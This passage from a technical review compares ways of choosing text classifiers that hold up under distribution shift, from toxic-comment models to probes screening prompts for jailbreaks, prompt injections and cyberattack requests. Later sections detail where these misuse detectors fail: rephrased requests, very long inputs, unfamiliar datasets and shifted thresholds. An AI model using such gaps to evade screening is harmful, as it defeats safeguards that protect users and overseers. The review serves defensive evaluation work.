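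To check that IRM's advantage came from ignoring identity, Adragna and colleagues added a yes-or-no indicator of whether each comment mentioned the identity to the input. This lowered ERM's accuracy after the reversal by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 2 to 6, so IRM did use identity less. It may have used the length of the comment instead. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, IRM got 62.3% after the reversal. With the average of the same vectors, which removes most information about length, it got 50%, no better than guessing. The relation between length and toxicity may be stable on news sites, but length isn't what makes a comment toxic, and they warn that it would be a poor guide on Twitter.

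The evidence for length is indirect, though. Averaged vectors contain much smaller numbers than summed ones, and training penalized large weights, which may have made the words harder to use than the identity indicator. With averaged vectors, ERM's accuracy after the reversal was only 12%, so it too had learned almost nothing from the words, although their average should still show whether a comment contains insults.

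The main weakness of the comment experiment is how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they drew 50 random combinations, discarded those that overfitted, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on the training environments and the reversed environment. They tuned both methods this way, but a moderation team has no labelled data from the reversed environment. On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only the training environments. The comment experiment doesn't include that comparison.

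### Environments made from a classifier's mistakes

The environments in that experiment depended on identity labels, which most comment datasets lack. Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel designed the method in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* for this situation. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference classifier, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that classifier fixed and give every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities until the classifier's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
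3. Train a new classifier on the two inferred environments with a method that uses environment labels.

Civil Comments has 269,038 training comments, which made step 2 slow, so Creager and colleagues devised a shortcut. They grouped comments by the reference classifier's score and separated toxic from non-toxic comments within each group. For this dataset, the shortcut put the comments the reference classifier got right in one environment and its mistakes in the other. For step 3 they used group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which minimizes the loss in whichever group has the highest loss, so the experiment does not test IRM training on comments.

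| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| Inferred environments | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| GroupDRO with the true group labels | 89.0% | 69.8% |

The method raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. It didn't need group labels for training, but Creager and colleagues used them to tune every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so a team with no identity labels couldn't repeat the procedure.

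Inferring useful environments also depends on which examples the reference classifier gets wrong, as the mirror-image version of Colored MNIST showed. In comment data, its errors include mislabelled and ambiguous comments as well as harmless mentions of an identity, and training harder on mislabelled comments is unlikely to help. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes a method that alternates between inferring environments and training the invariant model, so that each can improve the other. Creager and colleagues had also tried alternating updates but found no benefit.

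### From planted cues to natural ones

Adragna and colleagues sampled their comments to produce a large reversal. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), tested whether IRM's advantage holds when people introduce the cue into the data by accident. They used natural language inference rather than moderation. In this task, a classifier predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and the datasets have well-known shortcuts. For instance, a second sentence that contains a negation often contradicts the first.

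The researchers began with strings of letters and a planted cue. Next they inserted artificial marker tokens into real sentence pairs and fine-tuned BERT on them. Finally they used two natural cues, the wording of the second sentence and the number of words the two sentences share. To build environments for the natural cues, they trained a classifier that could see only the cue. They sorted examples by whether this classifier was right, wrong or undecided, then sampled so that the cue was right 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table gives results on test examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

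| Data and cue | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, planted cue | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences, planted token | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, wording of the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences, shared words (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM's lead falls from 100 points to about 4 with the planted token and to between 1 and 3 with the natural cues, where it is about as large as the variation between random seeds. A likely reason for the smaller lead with the planted token is that the sentences predicted the label better than the token did. A model trained without the token was right about 90% of the time, and the token only 80%, so ERM gained less by relying on the token. In Adragna and colleagues' data, identity was the better predictor, at 85% compared with an estimated 80.3% for the rest of the text.

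IRM was less accurate than ERM when a natural cue pointed to the right answer, by 6 points for the wording of the second sentence and by about 1 point for shared words. On examples with the wording cue, IRM would therefore be more accurate only if the cue pointed to the wrong answer in more than about 70% of them. ERM was also 1.8 points more accurate on examples without a clear cue.

Dranker and colleagues then tried two test sets that other researchers had built to expose the same kinds of shortcut. IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. They suggest that the shortcuts in those sets differ from the ones their environments targeted. IRM also needed a strong cue, present in most examples, and a large training set. With less data, some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy, a failure that a team could notice on ordinary validation data.

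### When the source is tied to the label

The three experiments so far date from 2020 and 2021, and only one chose its settings without the test environment or group labels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, May 2026) compares more methods and chooses settings in a way that is closer to what a team could do. It studies text from several sources that have different shares of positive labels, with hospital notes as the motivating case. If one hospital selects notes because they mention drug abuse, a classifier can learn that hospital's writing habits as a sign of drug abuse, and it will overestimate drug abuse there once the hospital stops selecting notes this way. The paper calls a change in P(Y | source) "provenance shift".

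They look for a classifier whose score is independent of the source within each class:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

where Z is the source. Missed-harm and false-alarm rates are then the same for every source at any threshold. If overall prevalence stays fixed, a change in which source the harmful texts come from doesn't affect the classifier's average loss.

Two of their six tasks concern harmful comments. One combines synthetic hate speech data with posts from a white supremacist forum. The other uses Civil Comments, where the source is whether a comment mentions Black identity. In the training and validation data, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive. They swapped these shares in the test data. For each method, they fine-tuned BERT with 16 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data, without using the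 test data.

These are worst-group accuracies after the swap, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 7 points:

| Training method | Hate speech | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51% | 51% |
| IRM | 51% | 54% |
| GroupDRO | 50% | 52% |
| Fish | 48% | 49% |
| Just Train Twice | 49% | 52% |
| Upsampling | 58% | 67% |
| Downsampling | 61% | 72% |

IRM's gain is now within the variation between runs. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) had reported that Fish, which rewards updates that help in every environment, beat the best baseline by 4 points on the worst group of Civil Comments. Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with extra weight on the first classifier's mistakes, much as Creager and colleagues in effect did, gained one point. The earlier gains didn't carry over to the swapped data, but these aren't failed replications, because the older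 papers didn't use that data.

Downsampling is a much simpler method that discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources, then trains as usual. If the label's share is 20% in one source and 80% in the other, this discards 60% of the data, which would leave roughly 2,000 training comments in the Civil Comments task. Downsampling still beat ERM by 21 points. It requires knowing each example's source and having both classes in every source, so it can't fix a collection where some datasets contain only attacks.

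IRM may perform poorly here partly because Tan and colleagues treat each source as an environment, and the two sources differ in prevalence. The constant P(Y | f(X)) that IRM is designed to produce then conflicts with their own objective, a constant P(f(X) | Y). This conflict can't be the whole explanation, because an adversarial method much closer to their objective, designed to make the sources indistinguishable within each class, got 45% on hate speech and 50% on Civil Comments.

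Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two sources per task and one direction of shift. The real association in Civil Comments is also much weaker than 20% versus 80%, so downsampling would probably help less there.

### Tests of the selection rule

These experiments all compare ways of training a classifier, and only a few of the results are relevant to choosing among classifiers that are already trained.

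A team choosing between Adragna and colleagues' two finished classifiers by held-out accuracy would pick ERM for all four identities. After the reversal, ERM would score 9.9, 8.4 and 4.8 points lower than the other classifier for the first three identities and half a point higher for the fourth.

How a team tunes ordinary training (ERM) may matter as much as the training method. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments was 61.6% when Creager and colleagues tuned it for the worst group, and 53.3% when Li, Kumar and Pathak tuned it on ordinary held-out data. This 8-point difference is larger than the gain from inferring environments, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

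Tan and colleagues tested selection directly in two ways. First, they followed ERM's accuracy on the swapped data throughout training. It never came close to accuracy on the original data, so even a team that could see the test labels wouldn't have found a good checkpoint. Second, they compared five runs that differed only in random seed and data sample, and found that worst-group accuracy before the swap didn't predict worst-group accuracy after it. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.98 on Civil Comments found by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, who compared a large, varied pool of models on test data with no such swap.

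Tan and colleagues found that the size of the shift predicted accuracy after it. For a fixed classifier, accuracy fell almost linearly as the shift grew. This is probably mostly because a classifier's accuracy on one source is an average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless texts, weighted by how common each is, so it changes steadily as the mix changes. Tan and colleagues recommend measuring this decline before deployment, and a team can use it to compare finished classifiers without retraining them.

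Adragna and colleagues' results for Black identity imply that ERM was right on about 93% of comments where mention and label agreed (toxic comments that mentioned the identity and non-toxic ones that didn't) and 43% of the rest, compared with 85% and 55% for IRM. ERM is therefore the better choice when mention and label agree in more than about 61% of comments. In the raw data, 28% of comments that mention Black identity are toxic, compared with 11% of those that don't. Balancing that data in the same way would give an agreement of about 64%. At that level the two classifiers are less than a point apart, and the choice depends on whether the team expects the association between mention and toxicity to weaken.

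## Evidence from prompt and misuse screening

Prompt classifiers usually learn from many public datasets and can use a prompt's dataset of origin as a shortcut, much as mentions of identity were the main shortcut in Civil Comments. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well such classifiers perform on unfamiliar data. None directly compares selection by held-out accuracy with selection by a stability signal, but most report enough to identify the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy and see how it performed after the shift.

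### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The most detailed experiment is in a workshop paper by Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity. It combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The benign prompts include office emails and ordinary questions.

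The main classifier is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with openly available weights. The model's final layer produces 4,096 numbers for the last token of each prompt, and logistic regression turns these into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, shuffling all the datasets together, training on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest, and rotating until every prompt had been tested. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of training at a time, and the AUC fell to 0.912. These AUCs mean that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation, and 8.8% of the time when the probe had not been trained on their datasets.

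The size of the drop varies a great deal. Six datasets come with an official test split, so the probe's accuracy on that split can serve as held-out accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test split | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
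| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so the differences are approximate. Held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of where the probe will fail. It was highest on Mosscap, where the probe lost 20 points, and lowest on Deepset, where the probe lost 2.5.

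Results on the other datasets are just as uneven. The probe caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on a smaller language model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent injections.

### Choosing among probes

Fomin repeated the experiment with three other language models:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with a dataset left out |
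|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Gemma ranks first in cross-validation and also has the highest left-out AUC. But Llama ranks last in cross-validation, behind two models that do 7 and 8 points worse than it on new datasets. A team that couldn't run Gemma and chose by cross-validation would pick a Qwen probe and lose those points. The cross-validation scores span only 0.3 of a point, so this is another case in which models with nearly equal scores differ widely on new datasets.

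Left-out accuracy separates the candidates better, but a few datasets can decide the result. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the Llama activations. It was more accurate than the linear probe on 11 of the 17 left-out datasets and tied on two. (There were originally 18 datasets, but one was so small that it was merged with a similar one.) The linear probe still has the higher average accuracy, 80.6% against 79.7%, mainly because it scored 25.6 points higher on one dataset of injected emails. If the datasets are treated as a random sample from a population, the standard error of the probe's 0.9-point lead in average accuracy is about 1.8 points.

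The choice of layer depends even more on one dataset. Averaged over all prompts, left-out accuracy was 82.3% for a probe on layer 27 and 74.2% for one on layer 25. About 6.5 of those 8.1 points come from BIPIA, a large collection of prompt injections. Without it, the two layers would be less than 2 points apart, so a team whose system never reads outside material would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

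### Coefficient retention

To see which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. A logistic regression on these features gives feature j a coefficient wⱼ. If wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient after retraining without dataset i, its coefficient retention is

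rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when the classifier is trained on all the data, 1.9 without dataset 1, 2.2 without dataset 2 and 0.5 without dataset 3. The ratios to the full-data coefficient are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.25, and the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. One real feature kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

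Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) count as shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the retention cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. Other measures make the coefficients look steadier. When a dataset was left out, the coefficients' order had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with their order in the full classifier, and 179 of the top 200 never changed sign. Retention is stricter because it takes the worst result from 18 retrainings.

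Like the invariance signals, retention can miss a shortcut that every dataset shares. It can also reject a useful feature if only one dataset contains the attacks it detects, such as attacks in several languages. Coefficients can move when two features carry almost the same information, because the regression can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions much.

Fomin also separates shortcuts that merely identify a dataset from those that look informative because they are active more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, 6 look informative, and a simple comparison of activity rates would not catch them. This count includes shortcuts that are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts. It rises to 11 if the required ratio is 1 and falls to 1 if the ratio is 2.

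Removing all 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.866 across the datasets with both classes. Other features probably carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and left-out AUC. Deleting unstable features from a classifier may therefore barely change how it behaves.

### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin then tried seven standard ways to make the classifier depend less on the dataset. These are the changes in left-out performance:

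| Intervention | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Removing the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

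None comes close to closing the 8.4-point gap, although the changes appear to be measured in accuracy and the gap is measured in AUC. The paper describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. The list doesn't include the IRMv1 or V-REx penalty, so the results don't test those methods.

In the last intervention, which did worst, Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, then removed the 16 directions in the activations that it relied on most. The classifier was 89% accurate. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference (0.02 points on average). Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about harm partly overlap.

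Some of this overlap arises because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. Removing the information that distinguishes an attack-only dataset from a benign-only one also removes some of the evidence of harm. Adversarial training has the same problem, because a network that couldn't tell the two datasets apart would also be unable to separate the attacks from the benign prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these methods would fail on datasets that each contain both classes.

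### How much of the gap to believe

Fomin checked whether single-class datasets explain the whole gap between cross-validation and left-out accuracy by looking only at datasets with both classes. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the gap on these datasets is 12.5 points, so single-class data doesn't explain all of it. With BIPIA, the paper reports a gap of 41.1 points. That can't be right for the main probe, whose 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA would allow a gap of at most about 21 points. Both figures may come from another version of the probe, so it is safer to treat the 12.5 as approximate.

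Pooling the scores creates another problem because a different classifier scores each held-out dataset, while the pooled AUC compares the scores as if they shared one scale. Suppose one classifier gives a malicious prompt 0.4 and a benign one 0.2, and another gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6. Each ranks its own pair correctly, but in the pooled data the first malicious prompt scores below the second benign one, so only three of the four comparisons are right and the AUC is 0.75. Part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore reflect mismatched scales rather than worse ranking. Separate AUCs for the datasets with both classes avoid this problem, and they still vary widely, from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

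Other choices make the left-out results look too good. For the language models other than Llama, Fomin picked the layer with the best left-out accuracy and reported that layer's left-out AUC, so these scores are somewhat optimistic. About 10% of prompts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset, and the copy stays in training when one dataset is left out.

Related datasets can help in the same way. HarmBench and AdvBench are similar sets of harmful requests. The probe caught 71% of the attacks in the two sets when only one was left out of training, and 45% when both were. Across all categories, leaving out a whole category at a time lowered pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points. Leaving out whole categories is the more realistic test if the team expects kinds of attack it has never collected, rather than new versions of familiar ones.

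### The PAN 2026 competition

PAN runs text-analysis competitions in which all entrants use the same data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one team's entries, including classifiers that decide whether an AI system's reasoning in response to a query is safe. The training examples had 40 to 56 steps of reasoning and were in one language. The test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages.

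The scores are macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of positive cases that the classifier finds, and macro F1 averages this over the two classes. Four systems have both a validation and a test score:

| System | Validation | Test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, a decision-tree method, with 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 | 0.274 |
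| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 | 0.386 |

Condrey calls this an inverse correlation between validation and test scores, and says that the system with the best validation score had the worst test score. The scores contradict both claims. Their correlation is about 0.84, and their rank correlation is 0.6. XLM-RoBERTa had the best validation score, and two systems did worse than it on the test. Choosing by validation score gives a test result 5 points below the best of the four systems and 3 points above their average. Systems with higher validation scores did drop more on the test, which may be what Condrey means, but the system that drops most can still have one of the best test scores.

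These four systems are weak evidence in favour of held-out accuracy too. A coin flip has a macro F1 of about 0.50 if the classes are balanced and less if they aren't, so none of the four clearly beat guessing on the test data, and their order on it may mean little. The systems that scored higher (0.551 to 0.660) relied on prompted language models and have no validation scores, so they couldn't have been ranked by held-out accuracy.

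Another task was to tell human-written from AI-written solutions. All the training texts were about mathematics, but 84% of the test texts were about other subjects, mostly business. Condrey sorted features by how often they take a non-default value. One feature was the presence of a heading that a particular AI model puts before its final answer. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and none of the test examples. The features that Condrey calls invariant include vocabulary measures that have a meaningful value for every text, such as the share of words that occur only once. Adding seven of these to the classifier raised F1 by 0.172 in validation and by 0.009 on the test.

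Comparing the two feature sets by validation score would have picked the better one, but would have predicted 19 times the actual gain. The small gain also shows that this kind of invariance guarantees little. A feature can have a value for every text even if its relation to the label changes completely, as might happen with word count when the subject changes from mathematics to business. The published figures don't show whether these features kept the same relation to the label.

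### Phrasing and alarming words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the surface cues that probes rely on, training each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset using the last layer of seven language models. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets was at least 98.8%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval flagged only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts and 29.0% of HarmBench prompts as harmful. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 15.2% and 7.5%, respectively.

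Some of this failure may come from a badly placed threshold, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy and not AUC. But moving the threshold wouldn't obviously help 9 of their 14 probes, which flagged a larger share of the benign prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

The training data were also much narrower than Fomin's. The linear probe on the same Llama model caught 90.8% of AdvBench when trained on 16 datasets. Much of that advantage depended on similar requests in the training data, as shown by the experiment that excluded both AdvBench and HarmBench from training.

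Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people word requests in these datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

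A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on held-out data, with most accuracies above 95%. High held-out accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require any understanding of harm, although this result doesn't prove that the probes use the same words.

The paper also compares probes on the first, middle and last layers of three language models. The middle layer had the highest held-out accuracy in all three, 0.1 to 0.3 points above the last layer. On AdvBench, it was 3 to 4 points better than the last layer for two of the models but 10 points worse for Llama. The first layer had the lowest held-out accuracy and caught the fewest attacks in all three models, so choosing by held-out accuracy at least avoided the worst layer.

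False alarms on specialist vocabulary can persist even when the training data include benign specialist text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute this partly to probes whose result can depend on a few high-scoring words. They trained a probe to flag an exchange only if it contains several suspicious passages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges it caught by about 36% relative to earlier probes. One of their two biology test sets takes its harmful examples from red-teaming and its benign ones from ordinary chatbot logs, so differences in style may inflate every probe's score on that set. The new probe also did best on the other set, which takes both classes from a single collection of biology conversations.

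### Inputs longer than those in validation

A validation set can also miss a failure because it lacks a type of input. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini on short prompts, partly because training on very long prompts took about 22 times the resources. Their validation set contained only short attacks and short benign prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. The test sets also included inputs of up to a million tokens, long conversations, and harmless security questions.

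The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from individual tokens into one score:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-input attacks missed | Benign long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average ("attention") | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
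| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores over a very long input dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Taking the maximum score avoids this, but a long benign input has many more tokens that could score high by chance. Averaging over short windows limits both problems.

On short attacks, the attention probe trained only on short inputs has a miss rate 1.4 percentage points higher than the window-based probe's, so a team that tested only short prompts would see little difference between them. Their overall weighted test errors are also close, at 3.5% and 2.6%, because that measure gives most weight to false alarms. The difference is clear only in the separate results for long inputs, where the attention probe misses nearly nine tenths of attacks. A stability measure computed only from short prompts would not have exposed this failure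 either.

Kramár and colleagues also provide some evidence for held-out selection. Choosing the random seed with the lowest validation loss for each design, instead of the one with the median loss, lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was 0.003. The choice of design made a larger difference. At their median seeds, the plain average had a test loss of 0.064 and the best design had 0.025. The chosen seed often did much worse on the test data than the best seed, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap.

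They picked the window-based design after seeing the test results, so its score probably overstates its performance a little. They also couldn't distinguish it statistically from two other leading designs. The differences on long inputs are much too big for either problem to explain.

### Rankings and thresholds

A classifier can still rank harmful prompts above benign ones after the data shift but make poor decisions because its threshold no longer fits. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested ranking and threshold fit separately in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns, using prompts from BeaverTails, then applied it to paraphrases, translations and a different dataset, WildJailbreak. They measured F1 at the original threshold of 0.5 and again after resetting the threshold using some labelled examples from the new data.

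| Test data | AUC | F1, original threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated and back into English | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 falls further than AUC wherever performance clearly drops. This comparison is weak evidence because the two measures have different scales and F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts. About 78% of the held-out prompts from the original source are harmful, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.87 on them. The rankings also got clearly worse on every test set except the one translated back into English.

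Resetting the threshold recovered at most 29% of the lost F1, and on the Chinese translations it lowered F1 slightly. Prevalence seems to account for much of the remaining loss on WildJailbreak. After Luo and colleagues reweighted the data so that both classes counted equally, the threshold from the original source gave an F1 of 0.790, and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. So for this classifier, a threshold chosen at a common prevalence transferred well. The gap stayed larger for two other kinds of score they tested.

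In a comparison of training methods, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and XGBoost all had a held-out AUC near 0.98 on the original source, so the team couldn't have used that measure to choose among them. On the shifted data, their average AUCs were 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75, respectively. These averages include some extreme cases, such as Japanese translations on which all three ranked most of the harmful prompts below benign ones, partly because of a flaw in the translations.

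Another of their checks shows how easily a classifier can score well on a test by using a shortcut. When they disguised the text of only the harmful prompts, AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89 because the disguise revealed the label. When they also disguised the benign prompts in the same way, AUC fell to about 0.5. A team that builds a shifted environment should therefore apply the change to both classes, unless it has good reason to think only attackers will make it.

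Fomin's results also show that a fixed threshold can transfer poorly. Each of the five benign datasets was left out of training in turn. At a threshold of 0.5, the linear probe's false-alarm rate on the left-out dataset ranged from 0.4% for Dolly to 17.4% for the Enron emails. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Such differences can change which classifier looks best. Gemma had a slightly higher left-out AUC than Llama, but at the default threshold its probes were at most 76.2% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the Llama probe.

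A team can set a threshold without labelled attacks by choosing the score that a fixed share of benign prompts exceeds. Luo and colleagues found that this method came close to the best possible detection rate on paraphrases. On WildJailbreak, where the benign prompts were different too, it caught only 3% of harmful prompts, while a threshold fitted to that dataset caught 25%. A team can avoid much of this loss by recomputing the threshold on its own live traffic, nearly all of which is benign, but no threshold will fix a classifier that ranks prompts poorly. Comparing candidates by the share of harmful prompts they miss at the same false-alarm rate therefore makes more sense than comparing their accuracy at their default thresholds.

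Fomin compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, when both flagged 3% of benign prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, and the probe caught 63.9%. For prompt injections, Llama Guard caught 27.4% and the probe 60.4%. Based on these figures, a team screening requests to a chatbot would choose Llama Guard, while a team screening the emails an AI agent reads would choose the probe.
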